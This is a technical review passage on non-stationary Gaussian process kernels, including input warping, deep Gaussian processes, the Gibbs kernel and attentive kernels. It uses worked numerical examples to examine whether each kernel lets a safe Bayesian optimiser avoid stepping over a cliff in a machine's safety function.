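### From geography to algorithm tuning

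Input warping comes from spatial statistics, where Sampson and Guttorp proposed it in 1992. According to *Deep Compositional Spatial Models* (Zammit-Mangion, Ng and colleagues, 2019), Sampson and Guttorp looked for a map from geographic coordinates to a new plane in which covariance depended only on distance. They built the map with multidimensional scaling, which arranges points so that the distances between them match given dissimilarities, and thin-plate splines, which interpolate smoothly. In 2003, Schmidt and O'Hagan replaced this construction with a Gaussian process prior on the map.

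Snoek, Swersky and colleagues (2014), in *Input Warping for Bayesian Optimization of Non-Stationary Functions*, applied warping to the tuning of machine-learning algorithms. Practitioners already searched some parameters, such as learning rates, on a logarithmic scale. The team wanted to learn the right scale from the results instead. They rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1 and gave each its own warp, the cumulative distribution function of a Beta distribution:

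$$w_d(x) = \frac{\int_0^{x} t^{\alpha_d-1}(1-t)^{\beta_d-1}\,dt}{\int_0^{1} t^{\alpha_d-1}(1-t)^{\beta_d-1}\,dt}.$$

Here $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$ are positive shape parameters for input $d$, and the denominator makes the warp end at 1. The slope is the Beta density, which is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so the warp never maps two different settings to the same point. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the warp leaves the input unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, it is steepest near 0, like a logarithm, and swapping the values makes it steepest near 1, like an exponential. Two large values give an S-shaped curve that stretches the middle, and two values below 1 stretch both ends. But a Beta density has at most one peak inside the range, so this warp cannot fit a safety function with two separate interior cliffs along the same input.

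The team put log-normal priors on the parameters, so $\log\alpha_d$ and $\log\beta_d$ are normally distributed. In the experiments, both logarithms had mean 0 and variance 0.75, which centres the prior on no warping. A user who expects a particular shape can move the centre. For example, giving both logarithms a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 favours S-shaped warps. At the median of that prior, the lengthscale in the middle of the range is about a third of the base value.

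Snoek and colleagues averaged over many settings of the warp and kernel parameters instead of picking the best one. They drew these settings from the posterior distribution using slice sampling, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. They tested input warping on five standard benchmarks, running each ten times. The table compares their results with the published results for Spearmint, their earlier Gaussian process optimiser, which had no warp. Each result is a mean and standard deviation, and a lower mean is better.

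| Benchmark | Trials without warp | Result | Trials with warp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin function (minimum 0.398) | 200 | 0.398 ± 0.00 | 40 | 0.398 ± 0.00 |
| Hartmann 6 function (minimum −3.322) | 200 | −3.133 ± 0.41 | 100 | −3.3166 ± 0.02 |
| Logistic regression | 100 | 7.3 ± 0.2 | 40 | 6.88 ± 0.0 |
| Online topic model | 50 | 1272.6 ± 10.3 | 50 | 1266.2 ± 0.1 |
| Support vector machine | 100 | 24.6 ± 0.9 | 100 | 24.1 ± 0.1 |

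Warping matched or improved every result and cut the number of trials on three of the five problems. It also converged faster on four other tuning tasks, including a neural network with 21 parameters. These are strong results for optimisation, but the benchmarks score only the best value found. A terrible learning rate uses some computer time but still supplies useful data, so the optimiser can sample both sides of a sharp drop in performance. The benchmarks also did not test whether the error bars were the right width.

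Snoek and colleagues claim that the method removes the effects of "mild input-dependent length scale variations". The default prior gives a sense of how mild. Both shape parameters must be near 20 to concentrate the stretching in a narrow band in the middle of the range, with a slope of 5. On the log scale, that puts each about 3.5 prior standard deviations from the centre. A slope of 5 at the end of the range needs only one parameter at 5, which is less than two standard deviations out. The default prior therefore suits logarithmic scales much better than a steep change in the middle of the range.

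### Oblique boundaries and jumps

A warp that treats each input separately can stretch only along the axes. Suppose a machine has two settings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, between 0 and 1, and its safety function drops sharply to unsafe values when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1. The drop is at $x_1 = 0.2$ when $x_2 = 0.8$, and at $x_1 = 0.8$ when $x_2 = 0.2$. Because every value of either setting has a drop, both warps would have to be steep across the whole range. The kernel would then have a short lengthscale everywhere, which makes it stationary again.

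*Bayesian Optimization using Deep Gaussian Processes* (2019) describes a remedy by Marmin and colleagues, who apply a linear map before the warp. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ can then become a single coordinate, with a warp that is steep only near 1. The linear map adds parameters to learn and cannot straighten a curved boundary.

No continuous warp lets the kernel represent a true jump, whatever the jump's direction. The warped kernel is still continuous, so a function with a jump still has infinite norm. A warp with a steeper slope approximates the jump more closely but never reproduces it. A discontinuous warp would work because it would put a gap between the inputs on either side of the jump, but the engineer would have to know where the jump is.

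### Learning the warp from safe data

The slope of 5 in the worked example depended on knowing where the drop was, which an engineer with readings only at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 could not have learned. The marginal likelihood of those readings depends on the warp only through $w(0)$, $w(0.1)$ and $w(0.2)$, so two warps that agree up to 0.2 and differ beyond it have the same likelihood. The warp's shape past the last reading therefore comes from the prior or from the formula the engineer chose for the warp.

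A Beta warp does carry some information from the explored region to the unexplored one. Its slope must average 1 over the range, so if equal readings on the plateau lead the fit to compress it, the warp has to stretch some other region, which might happen to help. But a longer base lengthscale explains the same readings just as well, and the data do not show where in the unexplored range the drop lies.

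When Snoek and colleagues tuned logistic regression, the learned warp for the learning rate became more extreme and less uncertain as they collected more results. A safe explorer collects few results beyond the plateau, so it has little data from there for learning the warp.

Augustinsson and Bridges (2026), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Finite-Library Input-Warped Kernels*, tested when a learned warp helps. After each experiment, their algorithm uses all the results so far to choose a Beta warp from a fixed list. They compared it with an unwarped kernel on constructed problems and measured the regret, the gap between the best possible value and the value at the last setting tried. On a function with a narrow peak, warping reduced the final regret from about 0.4 to 0.02. On a function distorted with a known Beta warp, it reduced the final regret from about 0.04 to 0.007, and the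 algorithm chose parameters of 28.0 and 8.1 when the true ones were 25.1 and 8.1.

The algorithm chose a warp even for a function that suited a stationary kernel. It then covered the left side of the range poorly, and the regret rose from about 0.0001 to 0.001. Each of these comparisons is a single run, so the effect sizes are uncertain. The last result still matters for safety, because a warp that compresses a region also increases the lengthscale there and narrows the error bars.

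Augustinsson and Bridges also built a problem in which the 16 initial measurements leave a blind spot, and ran it 50 times. Expected improvement, a common search rule, stayed trapped near a local peak even when they gave it the correct warp. Their own algorithm escaped in 47 runs because it samples where the upper confidence bound is highest, which draws it towards poorly explored settings. A safety rule forbids such settings until the lower bound clears the threshold, so a safe explorer cannot find out this way where its warp is wrong.

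### Deep Gaussian processes

If the data leave many warps possible, the model can keep all of them in play. A deep Gaussian process does this by making the warp a random function with its own Gaussian process prior. Booth, Renganathan and Gramacy (2024), in *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments using Deep Gaussian Processes*, use two layers. The first layer contains $p$ independent Gaussian processes, usually one per input, which turn the matrix of inputs $X$ into a matrix of warped inputs $W = [w_1, \dots, w_p]$. The second is an ordinary Gaussian process on $W$:

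$$w_i \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\, \Sigma(X)\big), \qquad \mathbf{y} \mid W \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\, \Sigma(W)\big),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix that a stationary kernel gives. Both layers are stationary, but the combination is not. Unlike a Beta warp, each $w_i$ can depend on all the inputs, so the model can stretch space across an oblique boundary.

The posterior has no closed form. Booth and colleagues draw from it with elliptical slice sampling, a Markov chain method designed for Gaussian priors, and typically keep thousands of sampled warps. For each sample $t$, they move the new input through the warp and compute an ordinary posterior mean $\mu^{(t)}$ and variance $(\sigma^{(t)})^2$. They then combine the samples by the law of total variance:

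$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\text{average of } (\sigma^{(t)})^2}_{\text{uncertainty under each warp}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } \mu^{(t)}}_{\text{disagreement between warps}}.$$

An optimiser that keeps only the best warp omits the second term and computes the first from a single warp that may be wrong. In the worked example, suppose the engineer considers two warps equally plausible, one with a slope of 1 everywhere and the other with a slope of 5 beyond 0.2. A single reading at 0 fits both equally well, so each keeps a probability of one half and the optimiser could return either. If it returns the first, the lower bound at 0.3 is 0.37 and the rule permits the step. Averaging over both warps gives a mean of 0.87, a standard deviation of 0.49 and a lower bound of −0.12, so the rule forbids the step.

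The average protects the machine only if the prior gives enough weight to steep warps. With the Matérn kernel and readings at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the same half-and-half average has a lower bound of 0.09, which permits the step, although the steep warp alone would forbid it.

Booth and colleagues argue that optimising instead of integrating over the posterior discards uncertainty that safety work needs, especially when data are scarce. They illustrate their deep model on a two-dimensional function with two flat regions and a steep drop between them, using 15 randomly placed measurements. The model followed the plateau and the slope more closely than a stationary model did, and its uncertainty was high both near the transition and far from the data. However, the random measurements covered both flat regions, and a safe explorer's measurements would not. The airfoil tests described later use a harder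 function.

Their method samples the warp at the measured inputs but uses its posterior mean at new inputs instead of drawing a random value there. This reduces the computation needed for prediction but omits some of the uncertainty about the warp at untried settings, where the edge of a plateau may lie.

### Maps that fold

A flexible warp can send two different settings to the same point. *Statistical Deep Learning for Spatial and Spatio-Temporal Data* (2022) calls this space folding and defines it as $w(s) = w(u)$ for distinct locations $s$ and $u$. The kernel then treats the two settings as identical, with a correlation of 1. For the machine above, a warp that rises up to $x = 0.15$ and falls symmetrically after it maps 0.3 to the same point as 0. A noise-free reading of 1 at 0 then gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0 at 0.3, so the rule permits the fatal step at any $\beta$.

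Folding worried spatial statisticians from the start. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues quote Sampson and Guttorp's warning that a folding map "usually results in a model that overfits the sample". They add that machine-learning researchers have largely not seen folding as a problem, because their applications seldom have a physical space to preserve. Sources disagree about whether a Gaussian process prior prevents folding. *deform* (2023), which presents software for such models, quotes Schmidt and O'Hagan's view that the prior tends to eliminate folds. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues say that warps drawn from a Gaussian process fold in general, because a Gaussian process can go down as easily as up.

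Their solution is to build the warp from simple one-to-one steps, because a chain of one-to-one maps is itself one-to-one. *Modeling nonstationary spatial processes with normalizing flows* (2025) notes that these maps suit only one or two dimensions and instead uses normalizing flows, which are neural networks designed to be invertible. Most neural networks are not invertible, and a later section covers what happens when one of those is used as the warp.

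In *Monotonic warpings for additive and deep Gaussian processes*, Barnett, Beesley and colleagues (2024) tested whether preventing folds improves predictions. They drew a Gaussian process for each input, exponentiated its values to make them positive, took their running sum, which can only rise, and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1. They used these rising curves as the first layer of a deep Gaussian process and compared it with an unrestricted one.

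Barnett and colleagues first tested the warps on a function with a steep cross on a flat tray, using 40 measurements and 30 repetitions. In the sample they plot, both warps from the unrestricted model folded back on themselves. The rising warps stretched the middle of the space, where the cross is, and predicted clearly better. They also gave the best results on a satellite drag simulation with seven inputs. On a simulation of a rocket booster re-entering the atmosphere, they nearly matched a treed Gaussian process, which splits the space into separate regions. The treed process had an advantage because it was used to choose the training data and generate the test values.

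These warps act on one input at a time, so they struggle with oblique boundaries, as Beta warps do. Barnett and colleagues suggest rotating the inputs first, but leave that to future work. Although they had no reason to expect the satellite's drag to change along the axes, the restricted warps still beat the unrestricted ones. At these sample sizes, preventing overfitting seems to have mattered more than the lost flexibility.

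A one-to-one warp can still squeeze a region almost to a point, which leaves the settings there almost perfectly correlated. Augustinsson and Bridges rule this out by requiring the warp's slope to stay between $1/M$ and $M$ for some constant $M$. A Beta warp's slope can be zero or infinite at the ends of its range, so they trim a small margin off each end.

### A warp and a varying lengthscale on the same problem

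An engineer can also keep the original coordinates and let the kernel's lengthscale vary with location. Millican, Furnstahl and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Convergence Patterns Across Modern Nucleon-Nucleon Potentials*, tried both approaches on a problem in nuclear physics. They used a Gaussian process to estimate the error from cutting off a series expansion of the force between two nucleons. The coefficients of the series depend on the particles' momentum $p$ and the scattering angle. They varied almost linearly with angle at low momentum but wiggled at high momentum. The fitted angular lengthscale fell roughly as $1/p$, which the team attributes to faster particles revealing finer angular detail.

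Their warp multiplies the angular coordinate by $p$ divided by 405 MeV, the largest momentum in the data. Their alternative keeps the coordinate and makes the angular lengthscale proportional to $1/p$. They report that the two methods give the same results if the training and test points correspond. They explain that the warp changes the numerator of the kernel's exponent, while the varying lengthscale changes the denominator. A grid that is even in the warped space has fewer points at low momentum when mapped back, so comparing the methods using an even grid for each would be unfair.

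That algebra is exact only for two points at the same momentum. For angular coordinates $a$ and $a'$ at momenta $p$ and $p'$, the warped distance is proportional to $|pa - p'a'|$, while the other kernel uses $p\,|a - a'|$. The case for equivalence in general therefore depends on the team's statistical checks, which found no difference between the two kernels on this problem.

Before warping, the model's intervals were too wide and contained the true values more often than they should have. After warping, with 14 training points instead of 30, the coverage was within the expected range. The team changed both the kernel's geometry and the set of training points, so the improvement can't be attributed to the warp alone. They also had data across the whole range and a physical argument for the shape of the warp, and a safe explorer can't count on having either.

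Millican and colleagues found that the warp took less computation, because each extra unknown in the varying kernel added a dimension to the grid of parameter values they had to search. But the warp is less flexible than the varying kernel because it keeps the amplitude constant, with $k_w(x,x) = k(w(x), w(x)) = \kappa^2$ at every input. If the safety function varies by small amounts on the plateau and by large amounts beyond it, only a kernel whose amplitude also depends on location can represent the difference.

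## How do kernels with a location-dependent lengthscale work?

An engineer can let the kernel's parameters vary with location instead of warping the inputs. The lengthscale becomes a function $\ell(x)$ that is long on the plateau and short where the safety function may drop. The difficulty is combining the lengthscales at two inputs into a valid covariance.

### The Gibbs kernel

Replacing $\ell$ with $\ell(x)$ in the squared-exponential formula does not give a valid kernel, because the result depends on the order of the inputs and a covariance must be the same in both directions. In the earlier example, the machine's safety function falls from 1 to −1 between $x = 0.2$ and $x = 0.3$. Suppose the lengthscale is 1 at the measured setting 0 and 0.2 at the candidate 0.3. The formula then gives a covariance of 0.956 with the first lengthscale and 0.325 with the second.

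Averaging the two squared lengthscales restores the symmetry:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{\ell(x)^2+\ell(x')^2}\right).$$

This is still not a valid kernel. Suppose, for this test only, that the lengthscale is 0.2 at −0.3 as well as at 0.3. The value at 0 then has a correlation of 0.917 with each of the outer values, which have a correlation of 0.011 with each other. These correlations are impossible, because two nearly independent quantities cannot each explain 84 per cent of the variance of a third. With noise-free readings at both outer settings, the usual formula gives a posterior variance of −0.66 at 0.

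In 1997 Gibbs proposed a kernel with an extra factor that solves the problem:

$$k(x,x') = \sqrt{\frac{2\,\ell(x)\,\ell(x')}{\ell(x)^2+\ell(x')^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{\ell(x)^2+\ell(x')^2}\right).$$

The proof that it is valid uses a convolution, a construction that Noack, Risser and colleagues (2026), in *gp2Scale*, also use to build new kernels. Imagine white noise along the input axis, meaning a random signal whose values at different points are independent. Let the function's value at $x$ be a weighted sum of this noise, with weights that form a bump of width $\ell(x)$ around $x$:

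$$b_x(u) = \left(\frac{2}{\pi\,\ell(x)^2}\right)^{1/4} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(u-x)^2}{\ell(x)^2}\right).$$

The constant in front makes the squared weights integrate to 1, so every value has variance 1. The covariance of two values is the overlap of their bumps, $\int b_x(u)\,b_{x'}(u)\,du$, and working out this integral gives exactly the Gibbs formula. For any inputs $x_i$ and any coefficients $c_i$,

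$$\sum_i\sum_j c_i c_j\,k(x_i,x_j) = \int \Big(\sum_i c_i\,b_{x_i}(u)\Big)^2 du \;\ge\; 0.$$

The left-hand side is the variance of a weighted sum of function values, so it can never be negative, as a valid kernel requires. The argument works for any positive function $\ell(x)$, including one that jumps.

### What the square-root factor adds

When the two lengthscales are equal, the square-root factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the squared-exponential kernel. The factor shrinks as the lengthscales become more different, because a wide bump and a narrow bump overlap poorly even when they share a centre. For lengthscales of 1 and 0.2, the factor is 0.620, which limits the covariance however close the inputs are.

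For the step to 0.3, the covariance is therefore $0.620 \times 0.917 = 0.569$. The standard deviation is 0.82 and the lower bound is $0.569 - 2 \times 0.82 \approx -1.08$, so the rule forbids the step. Without the factor of 0.620, the covariance would be 0.917 and the lower bound 0.12, and the rule would permit the step.

| Kernel, with lengthscale 1 on the plateau and 0.2 at $x = 0.3$ | Readings of 1 at | Step to | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Verdict |
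|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs | 0 | −0.3 | 0.956 | 0.293 | 0.37 | permitted |
| Gibbs | 0 | 0.3 | 0.569 | 0.823 | −1.08 | forbidden |
| Gibbs | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.365 | 0.696 | −1.03 | forbidden |
| Matérn-3/2 version | 0 | 0.3 | 0.519 | 0.855 | −1.19 | forbidden |
| Matérn-3/2 version | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.576 | 0.774 | −0.97 | forbidden |

The third row differs from the input-warping result, where the squared-exponential kernel permitted the step after three readings even though the warp had shortened the lengthscale to the same 0.2. Under the Gibbs kernel, readings on the plateau give only wide averages of the underlying noise, which constrain a narrow average at 0.3 only weakly. More noise-free readings would keep narrowing the error bar, but slowly.

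The row also shows a side effect, because the predicted mean at 0.3 is only 0.365 even though all three readings are 1. If the underlying noise is level, a narrow bump collects less of it than a wide one, so under this kernel a flat function tends to shrink towards the prior mean wherever the lengthscale shortens. This is useful when the prior mean is at or below the safety threshold, but it could mislead an engineer when the prior mean is well above it.

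The factor matters for gradual changes too. Expanding the Gibbs formula for two nearby inputs gives an effective lengthscale of

$$\frac{\ell(x)}{\sqrt{1+\ell'(x)^2/2}},$$

where $\ell'$ is the slope of the lengthscale function. If the lengthscale falls from 1 to 0.2 over a distance of 0.1, the slope is −8 and the effective lengthscale is about a sixth of $\ell(x)$.

An engineer can also let the amplitude vary by multiplying the kernel by $\kappa(x)\,\kappa(x')$. Doubling the amplitude at 0.3 doubles both the mean and the standard deviation there, so the lower bound after one reading moves from −1.08 to −2.15. The step is forbidden at either amplitude if the threshold is 0, but with a threshold of −1.5, doubling the amplitude would change the step from permitted to forbidden.

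### Stepping over the cliff

The Gibbs kernel depends on the lengthscale only at the two inputs it compares, not at the points between them. Suppose the engineer expects a cliff between 0.2 and 0.3 and another plateau beyond it, and so makes the lengthscale short at the cliff but 1 again from 0.3 onwards. The covariance between 0 and 0.4 is then 0.923, the same as if there were no cliff. The lower bound at 0.4 is 0.15, and the rule permits a step to 0.4, where the true value is −1.

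A warp with a slope of 5 between 0.2 and 0.3 and 1 elsewhere avoids this problem. It stretches the space between the two settings, so 0.4 moves to 0.8 and the lower bound is −0.65. With a Gibbs kernel, the engineer has to either keep the lengthscale short everywhere beyond the suspected edge or add something that reduces the correlation across it.

### Several inputs

Ovadia (2026), in *Covariance-Boosted Gaussian Processes for Spatiotemporal Irregularities*, traces the general form to Paciorek and Schervish in 2003. They replaced the squared lengthscale with a matrix $\Sigma(x)$, which can stretch differently in different directions and rotate from place to place:

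$$k(x,x') = \frac{|\Sigma(x)|^{1/4}\,|\Sigma(x')|^{1/4}}{\left|\tfrac12\big(\Sigma(x)+\Sigma(x')\big)\right|^{1/2}}\;\varphi\!\left(\sqrt{Q}\right),$$

$$Q = (x-x')^\top\left(\tfrac12\big(\Sigma(x)+\Sigma(x')\big)\right)^{-1}(x-x').$$

Here $|\cdot|$ is the determinant and $\varphi$ is an ordinary kernel written as a function of distance. The formula gives the Gibbs kernel when there is one input, $\Sigma(x) = \ell(x)^2$, and $\varphi(r) = e^{-r^2/2}$. $\varphi$ can also be a Matérn function, because a Matérn function is a weighted average of Gaussians of different widths, each of which gives a valid kernel.

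The matrices can give a short lengthscale across an oblique or curved safety boundary and a long one along it. But the number of unknown functions in $\Sigma(x)$ rises from three with two inputs to 55 with ten.

A common shortcut uses a single lengthscale function for all directions. The square-root factor then becomes

$$\left(\frac{2\,\ell(x)\,\ell(x')}{\ell(x)^2+\ell(x')^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

for $d$ inputs. For lengthscales of 1 and 0.2, it is 0.62 with one input but only 0.09 with five. A plateau reading then has almost no influence on a setting with the shorter lengthscale. This is cautious, but it also means that a needlessly short lengthscale can make a safe region very hard to enter.

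### Learning the lengthscale function

An engineer who understands the machine may need only a few parameters, such as a long lengthscale, a short one and the location of the change. Otherwise, modellers usually give $\ell(x)$ its own Gaussian process prior, typically on the logarithm so that the lengthscale stays positive. Chen, Khardon and Liu (2022), in *AK*, cite work in which a neural network did better than a second Gaussian process, but add that training any of these models is sensitive to the data and starting values. Noack and colleagues explain that the marginal likelihood of such flexible kernels has many local maxima, where an optimiser can get stuck, and sample the parameters by Markov chain Monte Carlo instead.

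Even a perfect optimiser would face a deeper problem. As Negarandeh and colleagues point out, many lengthscale functions can have similar likelihoods. Two readings are enough to show why. Under the Gibbs kernel with a fixed amplitude and noise level, the likelihood of readings at 0.2 and 0.3 depends on the lengthscales only through the correlation between the two values. The following pairs all give a correlation of 0.61:

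| Lengthscale at 0.2 | Lengthscale at 0.3 | Implied shape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | equally rough at both settings |
| 1 | 0.195 | smooth plateau, rough beyond it |
| 0.195 | 1 | rough plateau, smooth beyond it |

No pair of readings at these settings can distinguish between the three, although the last one puts the caution on the wrong side of the edge. Readings elsewhere narrow the choice, but the engineer generally needs several readings close to a location to estimate the lengthscale there, and near a cliff some of those would be unsafe. If the amplitude and noise also vary, the same data have even more possible explanations, because a scattered group of readings could indicate a short lengthscale, a large amplitude or noisy measurements.

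Ovadia tested a learned lengthscale on 155 soil samples from the banks of the river Meuse. The model had separate functions for the lengthscale, the amplitude and the noise, and because it was so flexible, its fit started from the values of a stationary model. Ovadia predicted each sample from the other 154 and repeated this for four metal concentrations and the ground elevation. A well-calibrated model should put 99.9 per cent of the errors within 3.29 standard deviations, so on average 0.16 of the 155 errors would fall outside that range. For each quantity, the learned model had between two and four errors outside it, compared with between 17 and 35 for a stationary model with parameters chosen by hand. The added flexibility helped here, but the error bars were still too narrow in the tails.

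### Choosing among fixed lengthscales

Chen, Khardon and Liu designed the Attentive Kernel for robots that map an environment from a limited number of measurements. It avoids learning a lengthscale function directly. The user fixes a set of lengthscales $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_M$ in advance, and the model learns how much weight each location should give to each one:

$$k(x,x') = \alpha\;\bar z(x)^\top \bar z(x')\;\sum_{m=1}^{M} \bar w_m(x)\,k_m(x,x')\,\bar w_m(x').$$

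Here $k_m$ is a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale $\ell_m$, and $\alpha$ is the overall variance. The vectors $\bar w(x)$ and $\bar z(x)$ are learned functions of location, rescaled to length 1. The weights in $\bar w(x)$ select the lengthscales. The product $\bar z(x)^\top \bar z(x')$ is a mask that equals 1 when the two vectors are equal and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Chen and colleagues included the mask because changing the lengthscale is not enough at a sharp transition, where the model should also stop using readings from the other side. The mask can exclude those readings even if both sides have the same lengthscale, whereas the Gibbs kernel would still correlate nearby points across the transition.

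Suppose the kernel for the machine has two fixed lengthscales, 1 and 0.2, and the mask stays at 1. The plateau settings put all their weight on the longer lengthscale, while the candidate at 0.3 weights both equally. The lower bound is −0.80 after one reading at 0 and −0.71 after three readings. The standard deviation at 0.3 cannot drop below 0.71 however many readings the engineer takes on the plateau, because half the variance at 0.3 comes from a component that those readings do not measure.

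The weights keep the lengthscale within the range the user chose, so the fit cannot drift towards an infinite lengthscale on a flat plateau. But both vectors have length 1, so the prior variance is $\alpha$ everywhere and the amplitude cannot vary. Negarandeh and colleagues add that the number of fixed kernels must grow substantially with the number of inputs.

### Mixing different kinds of kernel

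SEEK, the kernel that Negarandeh and colleagues propose, removes several of these limits. It resembles a single artificial neuron, with kernels in place of the usual inputs:

$$k(x,x') = \phi\!\left(\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m(x)^\top w_m(x')\,k_m(x,x') + b(x)^\top b(x')\right).$$

The weights $w_m$ and the bias $b$ are learned functions of location, for example small neural networks. The base kernels $k_m$ can be of different types and have their own parameters. The activation $\phi$ must have a power series with no negative coefficients, as $\exp$, $\sinh$ and $\cosh$ do. Sums and products of valid kernels are valid, so applying such a $\phi$ to a valid kernel gives another valid kernel.

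The weights are not constrained to have length 1, so the amplitude can vary along with the lengthscale. In a demonstration with one input and 50 readings, the team combined squared-exponential, periodic and Matérn kernels. The function was smooth in one part of the range and oscillated rapidly in another. The learned periodic component was nearly flat at a point in the smooth part.

The choice of activation matters for safety. With $\phi = \exp$, two inputs whose bracketed term is 0 still have a covariance of $e^0 = 1$, so a plateau reading influences the prediction at every other setting. For example, if the bracketed term is 1 when each input is compared with itself, the correlation between the two inputs is $1/e = 0.37$. With $\phi = \sinh$, their covariance is 0. The bias term can also link distant inputs because it does not depend on the distance between them.

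### An extra coordinate for a jump

A variably scaled kernel, which Audone and colleagues studied, needs only one additional function. It attaches a new coordinate $\psi(x)$ to every input and measures distance in the enlarged space:

$$k(x,x') = \varphi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\|x-x'\|^2 + |\psi(x)-\psi(x')|^2}}{\ell}\right).$$

This warp keeps the original coordinates, so it cannot fold two different inputs onto the same point, and it can only increase distances. For a one-dimensional input and a smooth $\psi$, the local lengthscale is $\ell/\sqrt{1+\psi'(x)^2}$, which is never longer than the base value $\ell$. If the engineer chooses a cautious base value, a badly chosen $\psi$ can only add caution.

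If $\psi$ is a step, the kernel becomes discontinuous and can represent a true jump. In the example, let $\psi$ rise from 0 to 1 at $x = 0.25$, with a squared-exponential kernel of lengthscale 1. This multiplies the covariance between any two inputs on opposite sides of the step by $e^{-1/2} = 0.61$. After readings of 1 at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the lower bound at 0.3 is −0.98. Because the reduction applies to every such pair, the rule also forbids the move to 0.4.

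### Covariances of exactly zero

The kernels that Noack and colleagues propose have *compact support*, which means that the covariance is exactly zero for some pairs of inputs. They use these kernels because a covariance matrix that is mostly zeros lets them fit an exact Gaussian process to millions of readings. For a safety decision, zero covariance also means that a reading at one input cannot help to certify the other.

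One version puts a Wendland function, which is zero beyond a fixed radius, into the formula of Paciorek and Schervish. Noack and colleagues cite Paciorek and Schervish to show that this kernel is valid, but the averaging argument given above for Matérn functions does not cover it, because an average of Gaussians is never exactly zero. Another version adds products of bump functions, $g(x)\,g(x')$, where each bump function is non-zero only in chosen patches. These products can link two distant patches without linking either to the space between them. This helps when a large data set has a repeating pattern, but a safe exploration algorithm with few readings would have little evidence for such a link.

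### Deliberately inflated error bars

Ovadia designed covariance boosting for satellite navigation systems, which send aircraft corrections for signal delays in the upper atmosphere. The method fixes the correlations and lets only the amplitude and the noise vary. It starts with a stationary model that deliberately underestimates both. It then whitens the readings by multiplying them by the inverse square root of the assumed covariance matrix, which would make them independent with variance 1 if the matrix were right. Where the whitened readings vary more than this, the algorithm raises the amplitude and the noise, repeating the process until the changes are small. It caps both quantities for the predictions to limit overfitting.

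Lastly, the method widens the error bars, most of all where there are few readings nearby:

$$\sigma_{\text{inflated}}^2 = \left(1 + \frac{\sqrt2\,c}{\sqrt{N(x)}}\right)\sigma^2.$$

Here $c$ sets the strength, $N(x)$ is a count of readings weighted by their closeness to $x$, and a minimum value for $N(x)$ keeps the inflation finite.

Ovadia simulated 5,000 functions with a disturbance in the middle of the range, where the amplitude was up to six times and the noise up to four times the normal level. Each model had 30 readings. Before the error bars were inflated, 98.7 per cent of the boosted model's errors were within 3.29 standard deviations, compared with 77.8 per cent of the stationary model's. After inflation the figures were 99.92 and 99.41 per cent, so only the boosted model met the target of 99.9. On the Meuse samples, the boosted model missed two to four samples per quantity before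 inflation, as the model with the learned lengthscale had, and none afterwards. The stationary model also missed none after inflation, and 155 samples are too few to confirm a rate of 99.9 per cent.

The method assumes that the correlations are known and correct, and the simulated disturbance left them unchanged. A plateau that ends in a cliff violates the assumption that the correlations are correct. In the example, a squared-exponential kernel with lengthscale 1 gives a standard deviation of 0.0024 at 0.3 after three plateau readings. Inflation would have to multiply that by about 200 for the rule to forbid the step.

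### The lengthscale beyond the plateau

As with a warp, readings at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 give no direct information about $\ell(0.3)$, so its estimate depends on the prior. A cautious prior is not enough if it also makes the lengthscale change slowly, because the long lengthscale fitted on the plateau then extends past the edge.

Suppose the engineer gives $\log \ell(x)$ a Gaussian process prior centred on a short lengthscale of 0.2, and the flat readings lead to a fitted lengthscale of 1 at all three measured settings. The prior needs its own lengthscale, which is the distance over which $\ell(x)$ is expected to change. If this distance is 0.2, the predicted lengthscale at 0.3 is 0.90, the lower bound for the safety function is about 0.9, and the rule permits the step. If it is 0.05, the predicted lengthscale falls back to 0.24, the lower bound is about −0.85, and the rule forbids the step. The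 engineer cannot tell which distance is right from the readings, because they are the same in both cases.

The same applies to the weights and masks of the Attentive Kernel and SEEK, which also have to extrapolate from the plateau.

Knowing where a sharp change may occur protects the machine. Audone and colleagues tested the effect of adding this knowledge to a kernel, using a function with a jump at 0.5, six evenly spaced readings and kernel parameters fixed in advance. Including the jump's location in the kernel raised the largest posterior standard deviation from 0.37 to 0.87, with the increase concentrated around the jump. The largest error fell only from 2.61 to 2.38, so a band of two standard deviations would still have missed the function somewhere.

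Engineers often have partial knowledge of this kind. The team that tuned the drone knew that positive gains would crash it, which would justify a short lengthscale as the gains approach zero.

The engineer may also use such knowledge to choose a different quantity to model. Soldát and Šmidl (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Expensive Simulators*, found that transforming a simulator's output into a smoother quantity before fitting the Gaussian process substantially reduced the number of simulations needed. When a robot is near an obstacle, the distance between them may change gradually while a score that records collisions drops abruptly. Where such a smooth measurement exists, the engineer can use it to detect the drop before the robot reaches it.

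## Do these fixes help at real failure boundaries?

The worked examples so far used an invented machine whose cliff is always in the same place. Researchers have tried non-stationary models on mountain terrain and a wing section, and have developed other methods for robots that crash. Most of these tests let the algorithm measure on both sides of the boundary, which a safe explorer cannot do, so they show how well a model describes a boundary once it has data from both sides.

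### Mapping a volcano

Chen, Khardon and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Robotic Information Gathering via Non-Stationary Gaussian Processes*, mapped the volcano Mount St Helens from limited elevation samples. A squared-exponential kernel smoothed away the detail around the crater and assigned low uncertainty to areas where its errors were large. On the same samples, the Attentive Kernel, which blends several fixed lengthscales, assigned those areas high uncertainty.

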